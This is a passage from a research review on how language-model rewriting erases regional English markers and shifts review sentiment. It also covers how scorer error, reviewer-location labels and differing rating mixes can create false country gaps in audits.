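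They also trained classifiers on original texts to predict traits such as gender, age group and political party, then applied them to rewrites without retraining. Average F1 scores fell by about six points but stayed above chance. The loss varied widely between traits. For gender, it was about a third of the classifiers' margin over a random baseline, but for age group it was 85%. *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found only a slight loss on the same traits, and few of the individual drops were statistically significant.

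After rewriting, the classifiers more often labelled Republican members of Congress as Democrats and young authors as old. Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting makes authors resemble certain groups. But these classifiers were frozen, so their default guesses could produce the same pattern, just as default guesses might explain the surplus of abstracts labelled "Korean".

None of these studies measured nationality. Many of the writers were American politicians and students, so the results show that rewriting weakens signs of identity within one country too. A loss of Indian markers is therefore not enough to show a difference between countries.

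### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email a boss to request two weeks' leave. As they typed, just over half the participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o of up to ten words each, which they could accept or ignore. This differs from rewriting because the model helps while the text is being written, so there is no finished original to compare it with.

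The researchers trained separate classifiers on the texts written with and without suggestions, so these results come from retrained classifiers. Accuracy at telling Indian from American authors fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60.0%, while always guessing the larger group would be right about 55% of the time. The larger drop for emails makes sense, because an essay about Diwali or biryani points to an Indian author whatever its style, while a request for leave offers few clues besides style. There were only 118 emails, so the email figures are rough.

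Suggestions changed Indian writing more than American writing. They moved Indians' texts closer to those of unassisted Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' texts closer to those of unassisted Indians by 0.12. Both shifts are small. Without suggestions, Indian writers also used a less varied vocabulary than Americans, and the suggestions closed this gap by changing only the Indian texts. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

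Agarwal and colleagues also found that Indian writers' texts lost cultural detail when GPT-4o suggested text. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Essays written with suggestions focused more on sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which are common to many festivals. No Indian participant chose sushi as a favourite food without suggestions, but three did with them. A model that polishes a finished review is less likely to replace the subject, but it could still swap a specific detail for a generic one.

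### Counting lost markers

Navneet and colleagues counted markers instead of using classifiers. They searched for 108 markers (52 Indian, 32 Singaporean and 24 Nigerian) in 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles before and after rewriting. Five small open models did the rewriting, each with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

The paper gives two very different rates of erasure, 10.26% and 53.1%. The texts contained 624 markers, and five models rewrote each text, so the models had 3,120 chances to erase a marker. When asked to make the text more professional and grammatical, they erased a marker 1,657 times, which gives the higher rate.

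The lower figure averages the erasure rates of individual texts over all three prompts in the study. A text with no markers has no erasure rate, and the paper states that the average excludes such texts, but the test comparing the five models suggests that it includes them. The test has 4 and 7,445 degrees of freedom. Adding one to their sum gives the number of observations, 7,450, which is exactly 1,490 texts times five models. Since there were only 624 markers, at least 866 of those texts had none. If the researchers counted each of those as zero erasure, they greatly lowered the average.

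The two rates are compatible on this reading. Under the "professional" prompt alone, the average per text was 11.56%, which is what a 53.1% erasure rate would produce if about 324 of the texts contained markers. The 53.1% is therefore the better estimate of how often these models remove a marker when one is present.

Neither rate can be used to compare countries. The paper gives no results by variety, and its list contains no American markers, so the 539 American texts had no listed markers to lose. A fair comparison would also need American markers, such as "gotten" and "restroom".

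The models erased 71.5% of politeness markers such as "kindly", 56.3% of grammatical markers and 37.1% of vocabulary markers. A variety that relies heavily on politeness formulas could therefore lose more than others. But the three lists have a similar mix of types, so if these rates held for every variety and each marker on a list were equally common, the models would erase 51% to 54% of the markers on each list. A large gap between, say, India and Nigeria would have to come from particular words or from how often people use them.

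A model that erases less doesn't necessarily preserve meaning better. Averaged over all texts, Qwen3-8B had the lowest erasure rate (3.5%) and Mistral-7B the highest (20.5%). But Qwen3-8B's rewrites were the least similar in meaning to the originals, and Mistral-7B's were the most similar.

### Asking a model to keep regional phrasing

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to preserve regional English. When Navneet and colleagues told the models to improve clarity and grammar "while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions", average erasure per text fell from 11.56% to 8.21%, a cut of 29%, with no loss in similarity of meaning. However, asking only for better clarity and grammar lowered the rate to 9.34%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from no longer requesting a professional tone, rather than from asking the model to preserve anything.

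If the same 29% cut applies to the markers themselves, the models would still erase about 38% of them. Some of the markers that remain may no longer convey what they did in the original. For example, a rewrite might keep "kindly" but lose the deference it expressed. The researchers call this false preservation, and Mistral-7B's rate rose from 8% to 23% under the preservation prompt. This is a subtle judgement, and the study didn't ask speakers of the three varieties whether they agreed.

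Forcing the model to copy markers tagged in advance works better. This reduced erasure by 47% in a small trial by Navneet and colleagues on 200 texts. Having the model write five versions and choosing one that balanced preserving the meaning with keeping the markers reduced erasure by 31%. Neither method would protect expressions that the researchers hadn't thought to list.

Naming the variety is less reliable. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked GPT-4o encyclopedic questions, their scoring method classed 79% of its answers as American. That share fell to 45% when they asked for British English. For StableLM-2-1.6B, a small model from a British developer, it barely changed, from 74% to 70%. The method labels every answer American or British, though a 50-word answer may contain little evidence for either. The remaining American share is therefore probably too high, but asking for British English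 still doesn't guarantee it.

A model can also exaggerate a variety of English. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 was asked to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English. It exaggerated the variety's features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language. Kou and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a small model on many examples of replies in dialect. The model began to use dialect with people who had written in Standard English, and some versions used several times as many Singlish features as the Singlish speakers they were replying to. Training on examples that also penalised excess dialect made the model match users' dialect more closely, with no detectable increase in dialect for Standard English users.

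A review site would make the equivalent mistake if its model added "kindly" to a review by an Indian who hadn't used the word. Telling the model to keep the reviewer's own expressions is therefore safer than telling it to write in Indian English, and it doesn't require the site to know where the reviewer is from.

### Does standardising help authors or harm them?

The case for standardising is that it can protect writers from readers and programs that treat other kinds of English unfairly. Ugwuanyi reviews evidence that language models reason less reliably about questions in African American English and match its speakers with less prestigious jobs. An applicant who expects such treatment has good reason to want standard prose. Sourati and colleagues mostly regret the loss of variety, but they acknowledge that writing is harder to use for surveillance or discrimination when it reveals less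 about the writer's identity.

Many writers also want the help. Utami and Sasano cite research showing that non-native speakers use language models for academic writing more than native speakers do. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, although Americans gained more speed from each suggestion they accepted. Some regional expressions also confuse readers elsewhere. A visitor from Brazil may not understand a review that says the park "preponed" a show, meaning that it moved the show to an earlier time.

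The case against standardising is that it treats a legitimate variety of English as a mistake and leaves the prejudice against it in place. If a screening program marks down Indian English, applicants have to change how they write even though the program is at fault. Ugwuanyi argues that models and their users treat the English of countries such as Britain and the United States as the standard of correctness. By that standard, "do the needful" is an error to fix, while an equally local American idiom passes as plain English.

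Standard prose can also count against its author, because readers can mistake a person's own English for a machine's. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote that the word "delve" in an email showed that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such formal words at school and used them long before ChatGPT existed. If a reviewer lets a model polish her text, readers may likewise think a machine wrote the review, and may then also think it is fake.

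Whether hiding a writer's origin is worth losing her phrasing depends largely on what else the reader knows. When a program processes only the text of an application, that text may contain the only clues to the applicant's origin, so removing regional markers could prevent real harm. Review sites, however, often print the reviewer's location beside the text. Standardising her English then removes her phrasing without hiding her origin from a prejudiced reader. The main remaining argument for it is clarity, which a light edit can usually provide.

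## Does rewriting change reviewers' opinions, and can sentiment scores tell?

Several studies have found that models change how favourable a text sounds, though the direction differs between studies. None of them compares authors by country. If that comparison relies on a sentiment scorer, the scorer's errors can produce a country gap that the rewriting did not cause.

### Summaries of Amazon reviews

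In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models each summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers call this label the text's framing and counted a change whenever a summary's label differed from its review's.

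The last two columns of the table add up the published figures for each kind of change.

| Model | Framing changed | Positive to neutral | All changes to a less favourable label | All changes to a more favourable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 6.2% | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 21.2% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

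For every model, the most common change was from positive to neutral, and Alessa and colleagues conclude that models tend to play down praise. But these are percentages of all reviews, and most online reviews are positive, so there are more positive reviews to change. Suppose that 80% of the reviews were positive and 10% negative. GPT-3.5-turbo would then have turned about 9% of the positive reviews neutral, but 39% of the negative ones. On those assumptions, a complaint is much more likely to be softened than praise, and a country whose reviewers complain more would have more of its reviews turned neutral.

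For three of the models, changes in opposite directions nearly cancel, so their average sentiment shift would be close to zero even though about 15% of the labels changed.

Some of those changes are probably the judge's mistakes. On 500 Amazon reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, it would report a change in about 15% of cases even if every summary were faithful. The real rate of false changes is probably lower, because a judge that misreads a review may misread its summary in the same way, and some of the 8% will be reviews whose text doesn't fit their stars. Still, three of the four models scored almost exactly 15%, and only Phi-3-mini's 34.5% is too high to be explained by the judge's mistakes.

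A change in sentiment label may not mean that the rewrite changed the reviewer's opinion. In the paper's own example, a reviewer calls a tablet "fun" and "useful", then lists its faults and says she is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled her review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. Many readers would call the original negative too, and if they are right, the summary preserved her opinion.

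### Rewritten arguments and hotel reviews

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve student essays and other short arguments, then compared the originals and rewrites on 57 measures. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, 46% of the texts became more negative, 27% became more positive and 26% stayed about the same. The paper gives the number of negative shifts as 335, but its percentages imply 355. The average sentiment score fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1.

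Huber and Niklaus interpret this as a move towards a neutral tone. It could equally be a small move towards the negative, since the texts started out mildly positive and either change would lower the average. Checking whether the initially negative texts became less negative would distinguish the two explanations.

They also measured each shift as a percentage of the original score, and counted anything within 20% as no change. Percentages exaggerate shifts in texts that start near zero. A rise from 0.01 to 0.10 is 900%, while an equal rise from 0.50 to 0.59 is 18% and counts as no change. As a result, the mean shift was +629% although the median was −15%. An audit should use the simple difference d instead.

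*The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) found the opposite shift in hotel reviews. It used GPT-4o-mini to improve TripAdvisor reviews written before 2013. In a sample of 1,000, VADER scored the rewrites as slightly more positive and less negative than the originals. A separate classifier found 22 different dominant emotions in the originals and 14 in the rewrites. However, the prompt included the reviewer's star ratings and asked for text that matched them. Since 72% of the reviews had four or five stars, some of the increase in positivity may come from the ratings rather than from polishing.

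Alessa and colleagues, Huber and Niklaus, and Ziv and colleagues don't break their results down by the author's country. Their studies show that models can change the tone of a text, but they don't show whose opinions the models change most.

### What each instrument misses

A model might rewrite the invented review "The staff were rude, and the ride we queued two hours for was broken" as "The staff could have been friendlier, and the ride we queued two hours for was out of order." The rewrite keeps every fact but weakens the complaint about the staff. Whether an audit detects this change depends on the measure it uses.

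If a rewrite drops "rude" and adds "friendlier", a word-list scorer would detect the change but probably overstate it, because the text loses a negative word and gains one the scorer may count as praise. Word-list scorers also miss complaints that contain no emotional words, such as "we queued two hours". They take little compute, and anyone can see why a text got its score, but a fixed list suits some varieties of English better than others. If the list counts "kindly" as a positive word, "kindly carry your own water" gets a positive score, and changing it to "bring your own water" makes the review appear less positive.

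VADER, which the Disneyland study used, also treats exclamation marks, capital letters and intensifiers such as "very" as signs of stronger feeling. Models delete many of these. Chen and Chen found that Llama-3.1-8B removed all exclamation marks from 71% of the messages that had them, and all intensifiers from 65%. VADER's scores will therefore tend to move towards zero after polishing, even if a reader would find the opinion just as strong.

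A single net score can also hide changes, because increases in positive and negative words partly cancel out. Abdulhai and colleagues counted the two separately and found that models' general revisions of student essays raised the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%. When students revised their own essays, the changes were typically under 5%.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can use word order, so it has a better chance of recognising "could have been friendlier" as criticism. But it can also react to changes in style. In *Simpler becomes Harder*, Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024) gave classifiers original sentences paired with simplified versions that people had written or matched to them. The classifiers, which predicted topic, emotion, sentiment and similar features, changed their labels for about 20% of pairs on average and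 up to 50% in English. Not all of these changes are errors, because strong simplification sometimes removes information. Many of the sentiment changes were also small, and the rate of sentiment changes fell by more than 20 percentage points when the researchers ignored moves of one step on the five-step scale.

A star-rating predictor is a classifier trained on the ratings reviewers gave, so nobody has to be paid to label the texts. An auditor can compare its predictions for the original and the rewrite. However, a rating covers the whole visit, including things the review never mentions. Whole stars are also coarse, so the invented review might get two stars in both versions even if the rewrite changed its opinion. Ratings may also be harder to infer in some language varieties, as native speakers found with Taiwan Mandarin hotel reviews in *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure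 LLMs' Performance Disparities* (2025).

Embedding similarity is the measure most likely to miss the softened complaint. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, treats each list as a direction, and measures how closely the directions match, with 1 meaning they are the same. Both versions of the review are about staff, a two-hour queue and a ride that didn't work, so they would score as very similar.

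In the Amazon study, similarity was a poor guide to changes in tone. Phi-3-mini's summaries had an average similarity of 0.827 to the beginning, middle and end of the reviews, and GPT-3.5-turbo's averaged 0.833, but Phi-3-mini changed the framing more than twice as often. When Alessa and colleagues told Llama-3.2-3B to cover the whole text and preserve its sentiment, similarity rose from 0.847 to 0.891, but the rate of framing changes also rose, from 14.9% to 24.0%. Similarity is still useful for catching rewrites that drop or invent content.

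A model judge is a language model that labels or compares texts. Researchers can ask it the exact question, such as whether the complaint about the staff became weaker, and should show it both versions. Chen and Chen had Qwen3-14B rate the hostility of polished messages without seeing the originals. Telling it that an AI had polished them and asking what the writer had really felt recovered only 6% of the lost accuracy. A judge may also prefer the same style as the rewriting model, particularly if they are the same model, and treat a softened complaint as merely better written.

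Human ratings are the closest available substitute for a true answer, provided the raters understand the author's English. A British reader may take "could have been friendlier" as a serious complaint, while an American may take it as a mild one. Raters can also disagree about the same text. In Huber and Niklaus's study, two raters with a background in computer science compared originals with rewrites. They preferred the rewrite 79% of the time and agreed with each other on 65.83% of the texts. That is no better than chance, since two raters who each picked the rewrite 79% of the time at random would agree on about 67% (0.79² + 0.21²). Tone may be easier to agree on than the quality of arguments, which these raters were judging, but an audit that reports only raw agreement can make unreliable ratings look reliable.

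### How a scorer's error becomes a country gap

Let t be the score that readers who know the author's variety would give a text on average, and let e be the scorer's error. The score is then s = t + e for the original and for the rewrite. Substituting this into d = s(rewrite) − s(original) gives

d = [t(rewrite) − t(original)] + [e(rewrite) − e(original)]

The observed shift is the true shift plus the scorer's error on the rewrite minus its error on the original. If the two errors are equal, they cancel. But rewriting often changes the variety of English, and the scorer's error may change with it.

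Suppose a scorer rates Indian English 0.10 too low and standard American English correctly. Suppose also that a model rewrites reviews from both countries into standard English without changing anybody's opinion.

| Reviewer location | True score, before and after | Scored original | Scored rewrite | Observed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| United States | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

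The model only removed the phrasing that the scorer was misreading. But the country gap appears to be +0.10, so an auditor would report that the model makes Indian reviews more favourable. With 100,000 reviews from each country, the auditor would only measure the same false gap more precisely.

The error can also hide real bias. If the model left the opinions in Indian reviews unchanged but made American reviews 0.10 more favourable, both countries would show a shift of +0.10 and the gap between them would be zero.

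For the country gap, only the difference between countries matters:

observed gap = true gap + (mean change in error for A − mean change in error for B)

If a scorer overrates polished prose by the same amount for every country, the error cancels out when countries are compared. But an error tied to regional markers remains, and it grows as the model removes more of them. If a light edit removed half the markers and the error fell in proportion, the false gap would be 0.05 instead of 0.10. An auditor comparing a light edit with a heavy one could then conclude that heavy editing distorts Indian opinions more, even though the only difference is that it removes more Indian English.

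### Do sentiment tools score some groups lower?

The closest test of this problem concerns a variety of English within one country. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a Gemini model to translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into Standard American English, then used six open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters to label the sentiment of each version. Depending on the model, the labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs.

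The translation might have changed the sentiment itself, so the researchers had three native speakers check 2,000 examples. They also translated the standard versions back and recalculated agreement using only tweets whose back-translation kept the original label and sounded natural to the speakers. For Gemma-3, agreement between the two varieties rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%, so translation errors explain little of its inconsistency.

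These figures don't show the direction of the changes. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), a paper mainly on Arabic, cites work from 2025 in which language models were much more likely to label African American English negative. Rewriting a review from that dialect into standard English would then make the reviewer seem more positive, even if the opinion stayed the same.

Choosing a model judge from another country may not avoid bias against dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models, including some from East Asia, the Middle East and Europe. Nine associated speakers of African American English with more negative adjectives when the speaker was a neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a roommate. The paper tested attitudes to speakers, not sentiment labels, but its results are a reason to check a model judge before trusting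 it with dialect.

The evidence on national varieties of English is mostly about accuracy. Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) built *BESSTIE*, a set of Google Places reviews and Reddit comments in Australian, Indian and British English, with sentiment labels by native speakers of each. Their *Dataset Details* (2025) reports that models do worse on Indian English, which has more dialect features and more mixing with other languages. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), skills learned on varieties such as British English transfer less well to ones such as Indian English, especially for sarcasm. This matters for reviews because sarcastic complaints can use positive words, as in "great, another two-hour queue".

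Lower accuracy creates a false country gap only if the errors lean one way, as they must to produce the 0.10 in the example. If a tool scores half of its misread Indian reviews too high and half too low, by similar amounts, the average becomes noisier but doesn't shift. An accuracy figure can't show whether the errors lean one way. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024), an earlier trial by the BESSTIE team, found that results also depended on how the researchers sampled the reviews and defined the labels, so a difference in accuracy may not carry over to another dataset.

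Names can change scores too. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) replaced the names of people in 8,891 English tweets with common names from different countries, then ran four popular classifiers. The table shows the percentage change from the original tweets in the number of tweets given each label.

| Inserted names | Negative sentiment | Anger | Hate speech |
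|---|---|---|---|
| British | +5.4% | +2.7% | +23.5% |
| Indian | +7.9% | +8.7% | +10.0% |
| Moroccan | +4.2% | +60.3% | +2.0% |

Negative labels rose for every country. Barriere and Cifuentes attribute this to names that didn't fit the tweets, so the differences between countries are more informative than the rises. Those differences depend on the classifier. Moroccan names produced fewer negative labels than British names but far more anger labels, and British names produced the most hate-speech labels of the three countries. A tool may therefore pass a bias test for sentiment but fail one for anger.

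Barriere and Cifuentes also found that names got slightly more positive scores when the underlying language model assigned them a higher probability, though the correlation was weak (about −0.14 between improbability and positive sentiment). Among whole English tweets, however, the less probable ones were slightly less likely to be labelled negative, so the result for names may not explain why unfamiliar dialect scores low. In an audit, a rewrite that changes "our guide Rajesh" to "our guide" may change the score without changing the opinion.

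Sentiment tools trained on reviews have similar faults. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) trained sentiment models on Amazon reviews and tested them on pairs of sentences that differed only in whom they mentioned, such as "that person" and "that Korean person" in Japanese. They subtracted the minority version's score from the other version's and averaged the results. Simple word-counting models were the most biased, and the German one sometimes switched from very positive to very negative. Models first trained on large amounts of general text were less biased overall, but their scores showed many small changes instead of a few extreme ones, a difference the average alone would not have revealed.

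Both name studies changed the people mentioned in a text but kept its dialect fixed. They show that sentiment scores can depend on those people's origin, but they don't provide a way to correct the scores of reviews written in Indian or Nigerian English.

### Correcting the scores

An auditor can measure the scorer's error directly by scoring rewrites that change only the variety of English. A speaker of Indian English could put 200 Indian reviews into standard English while keeping the strength of every opinion, and a second speaker could check the pairs. Any average shift in sentiment score on these pairs is scorer error. The auditor would do the same for each country, since British and Australian reviews also lose regional markers when rewritten.

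Human edits don't read like a model's prose, though, so the auditor should also calibrate on real rewrites. This means having raters score a random subsample of originals and rewrites from each country on the same scale as the tool. The average difference between tool and raters is its error, which the auditor calculates separately for originals and rewrites:

corrected shift = observed shift − (mean error on rewrites − mean error on originals)

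In the Indian example, the mean error is −0.10 on originals and 0 on rewrites, so the corrected shift is 0.10 − (0 − (−0.10)) = 0. Calibrating only on originals isn't enough, because subtracting the same error from both versions would leave the observed shift unchanged.

The size of the rated subsample limits how small a gap the audit can detect. Suppose the change in the tool's error has a standard deviation of 0.30 across reviews. With 200 rated pairs per country, the standard error is 0.30/√200, or 0.021, for each country's correction and 0.030 for the gap between two countries. Calibration alone then gives the gap a margin of error of about ±0.06, so a corrected gap of 0.04 could not be distinguished from zero, however many reviews the tool had scored. The subsample also needs enough furious and mild reviews, because a tool may misread furious reviews more than mild ones.

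The auditor can also retrain the scorer on rewrites, as with a location classifier. When Chen and Chen did this for hostility, using the original messages' human labels, they recovered 39% of the accuracy the old classifier had lost on Llama-3.1-8B's rewrites. Most of the remaining loss seems to be real. They also translated the messages into German and back, which changed about a fifth of the words, but the old classifier kept 92% of its ability to rank hostility. A control like this shows how much rewording in general affects a scorer.

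Using several scorers helps if they work differently. A word list, a trained classifier and a model judge are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, so a country gap that appears in only one of them is suspect. Even a gap that appears in all three may not be real, because they may all score American English most accurately and could show the same false shift for Indian reviews.

For that reason the raters have to know the variety. They should score originals and rewrites in mixed order, without being told which is which, although the phrasing will often give it away. They should then see each pair side by side and say whether any complaint or praise became weaker, stronger or disappeared. At least two people should rate each text, and the auditor should compare their agreement with the level expected by chance. If raters from the reviewer's country and raters from elsewhere disagree about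 a rewrite, both answers are worth keeping. Raters from the reviewer's country can judge whether it still expresses what the reviewer meant, while the others can judge how it will come across to the site's foreign visitors.

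## What does a reviewer's location record, and what else differs between countries?

Every gap between countries depends on the data column that assigns each review to a country, and that column often records something other than nationality or language variety. Reviewers assigned to different countries also give different ratings, visit different places and write about different things. Any of these differences can produce a gap without the model treating anyone unfairly.

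### Where the label comes from

Three datasets of reviews from the hotel site Booking.com describe the reviewer's location differently. *accommodation reviews*, the company's own release of about 1.6 million English reviews from 2023, gives the country from which the guest made the reservation. *515K-Hotel-Reviews-Data-in-Europe*, which an outside user scraped from the site, gives the "Nationality of Reviewer" but doesn't explain how nationality was determined. *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities*, the study of Mandarin hotel reviews, uses the nationality or region that users specified themselves. An Indian engineer who lives in Singapore and books a room while on holiday in Italy could therefore count as Italian in the first dataset and Indian in the third.

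The label can be even less informative than that. Booking sites often show a flag beside a review, but *Assessing Guest Nationality Composition from Hotel Reviews* (Gröger, Pouly and colleagues, 2023) points out that the flag sometimes reflects only the reviewer's IP address. A guest who posts from the hotel would then get the flag of the country she is visiting.

*TripAdvisor Restaurant Reviews* (2025), a dataset from the same site as the Disneyland reviews, lists location with the user's name, as a fact about the user rather than the review. If the Disneyland labels come from the same kind of profile, a British nurse who moves to Sydney is still labelled "United Kingdom" until she edits her profile. *Are Large Language Models Ready for Business Integration?* (Mboli, Marko and Yemson, 2025) describes the Disneyland field as the country the reviewer originates from. That reading is risky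 because Singapore and Hong Kong, which both have many foreign residents, are among the ten most common locations in the paper's data.

Some researchers label a review by the location of the place reviewed, as Srirag and colleagues did in their earlier trial with Google reviews. They left out tourist attractions to avoid reviews by foreign visitors. Two of the researchers, native speakers of British and Indian English, then guessed whether each of 150 reviews was Australian, British or Indian. They agreed on only 62, with a kappa of 0.191 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In half of their disagreements, one chose Australian and the other British. The team came to doubt that place-based labels capture language varieties well. But the labels may be better than this suggests, because a short review by a Londoner may contain nothing recognisably British.

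### Missing entries and missing people

The documentation of the 515K dataset reports no missing nationalities among 515,738 reviews. But it lists 227 distinct values, more than there are countries, so some must be territories or placeholders. In the same file, empty complaint fields contain the words "No Negative", and an audit that doesn't filter these out will give them to the model to rewrite as if they were complaints. The file's creator also removed punctuation and capital letters from every review, so a model that restores them will appear to edit every review heavily.

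Dropping reviews without a location is safe only if they resemble the rest, which an auditor can check by comparing their ratings and lengths. Guessing the country from the text can also introduce errors. When Gröger and colleagues looked for mentions of other guests' nationalities in German hotel reviews, a keyword search had an F1 score of only 31.3, partly because it matched phrases like "beim Italiener", which means "at the Italian restaurant". Their trained model reached 93.2, but a complaint that the hotel was full of Italians is little evidence of the reviewer's own country.

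Rewrites can be missing too. Mboli and colleagues set out to simplify all 42,654 Disneyland reviews with Google's chatbot Bard but obtained responses for only 3,324, a quarter of which were errors or remarks by Bard about itself. If their program worked through a file sorted by park, the rewrites would mostly reflect the mix of reviewers' countries at one park.

Most visitors never post a review. According to Zhu, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions*, people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to review than the "silent majority" with moderate ones. Gröger and colleagues say that some nationalities are keener to write reviews than others, so they counted the guests mentioned in reviews instead of the reviewers. Dataset creators may filter the reviews further. Booking.com's release includes only reviews that cover at least three topics,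 so it will under-represent any country whose guests write briefly. An audit of such data can show how a model treats the reviews in it, but not how the model would treat the writing of a country's whole population.

### Wrong labels usually shrink the gap

Suppose that rewriting truly raises the sentiment of Indian reviews by 0.20 on average and that of American reviews by 0.10, a gap of 0.10. Suppose also that 15% of the reviews under each label really come from the other country. The averages the auditor sees are

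India label: 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.185

United States label: 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.115

The observed gap is 0.07, or 70% of the true one. In general, if p is the share of reviews under a label that belong there,

observed gap = (p for A + p for B − 1) × true gap

and here 0.85 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove this for a broad class of fairness measures that compare two groups' averages. If the two shares add up to exactly 1, the labels carry no information and the observed gap is zero however biased the model is.

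The 85% must be the share of reviews labelled "India" that are Indian. If one country supplies far more reviews than the other, this can be very different from the share of Indian reviews that are labelled correctly.

An auditor who knows the error rates can estimate the true gap by dividing the observed gap by 0.70. This also widens the margin of error, so 0.07 ± 0.03 becomes 0.10 ± 0.043. Detecting the smaller observed gap as reliably as the true one takes about twice as many reviews (1/0.70² = 2.04).

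All this assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) uses the same formula for groups that a program has guessed, and states the same assumption. Expatriates could easily break this assumption. If the Indians labelled as being in the United States have lived there for years and write like their neighbours, rewriting might raise their reviews by only 0.10. The American average would then be correct, the observed gap would be 0.085, and dividing by 0.70 would overstate the true gap as 0.12. If the mislabelled reviews were unusually harsh and the model softened them a lot, the observed gap could even be larger than the true one.

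Guessing missing countries with a location classifier is especially likely to break the assumption. The classifier will identify Indian reviewers who write "kindly" and miss those who don't, so the reviews it labels Indian will be the ones whose wording a model changes most. With many countries, the mislabelled reviews also come from several countries, so the two-country formula no longer applies.

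### The same treatment can produce a gap

Even if every reviewer's country is labelled correctly, the average effect of rewriting can differ between two countries because their reviewers had different things to say. If a model makes every five-star review 0.10 less favourable and every other review 0.05 more favourable, whatever the reviewer's country, the average change will still differ between countries with different shares of five-star reviews.

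| Country | Five-star reviews | Contribution of five-star reviews | Contribution of other reviews | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.80 × −0.10 = −0.08 | 0.20 × 0.05 = +0.01 | −0.07 |
| B | 40% | 0.40 × −0.10 = −0.04 | 0.60 × 0.05 = +0.03 | −0.01 |

The averages differ by 0.06, although reviewers who gave the same rating got the same treatment. Statisticians call this confounding because a third factor, here the rating, is related to both the country and the outcome.

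Ratings differ between groups of reviewers. *Understanding the Impact of Culture in Assessing Helpfulness of Online Reviews* (Alanezi, Albadi and colleagues, 2023) compared 373,750 Arabic hotel reviews with 515,738 English ones. Four- and five-star ratings made up 67.6% of the Arabic reviews and more than 86% of the English ones. If a model lowered four- and five-star reviews by 0.10 and raised the rest by 0.05, the average change would be −0.051 for Arabic and −0.079 for English, a gap of about 0.03 even though the model treated both languages the same way.

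The pattern at the top of the scale reversed for books, where five-star ratings made up 38% of the Arabic reviews and 30.9% of the English ones. An auditor therefore can't measure the generosity of each country's reviewers just once and apply the same correction to every type of review.

Alanezi and colleagues attribute these differences to culture, but their evidence for hotels is weak. Their English reviews come from the 515K dataset, which covers luxury hotels in Europe, while their Arabic reviews are of other hotels. Better hotels would earn higher ratings from anyone. The study also compares languages rather than countries, and many people who review European hotels in English are not from English-speaking countries. The comparison is still good evidence that two large collections of reviews can differ greatly in their ratings, and such a difference is enough for confounding, whatever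 its cause.

The reviews also differed in length. One-star hotel reviews averaged 51 words in English and 28 in Arabic, partly because Arabic often joins several words into one. Five-star reviews were shorter in both languages, at 30 and 18 words. A limit on the length of a rewrite would therefore cut more from complaints than from praise, and more from reviews in whichever country has reviewers who complain more.

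Reviews with the same star rating may differ in tone. VADER classified about 70% of the Arabic hotel reviews with one or two stars as negative, but only 40% of the English ones. VADER works only on English, so the researchers translated the Arabic first, and some of the difference may come from translation. If the rest is real, a model could have much more anger to soften in some reviews than in others with the same rating.

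Place and topic can confound a comparison in the same way, since British and American reviewers of Disneyland mostly visited different parks. One British visitor in the dataset gave Paris three stars and was "Disappointed with size compared to florida counterpart". A model that drops comparisons with other parks would remove the main point of that review and might leave a Californian's complaint about parking unchanged. British reviews would then lose more because of what the visitors compared, not because of their English.

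### Taiwanese and Mainland Chinese reviews of the same hotels

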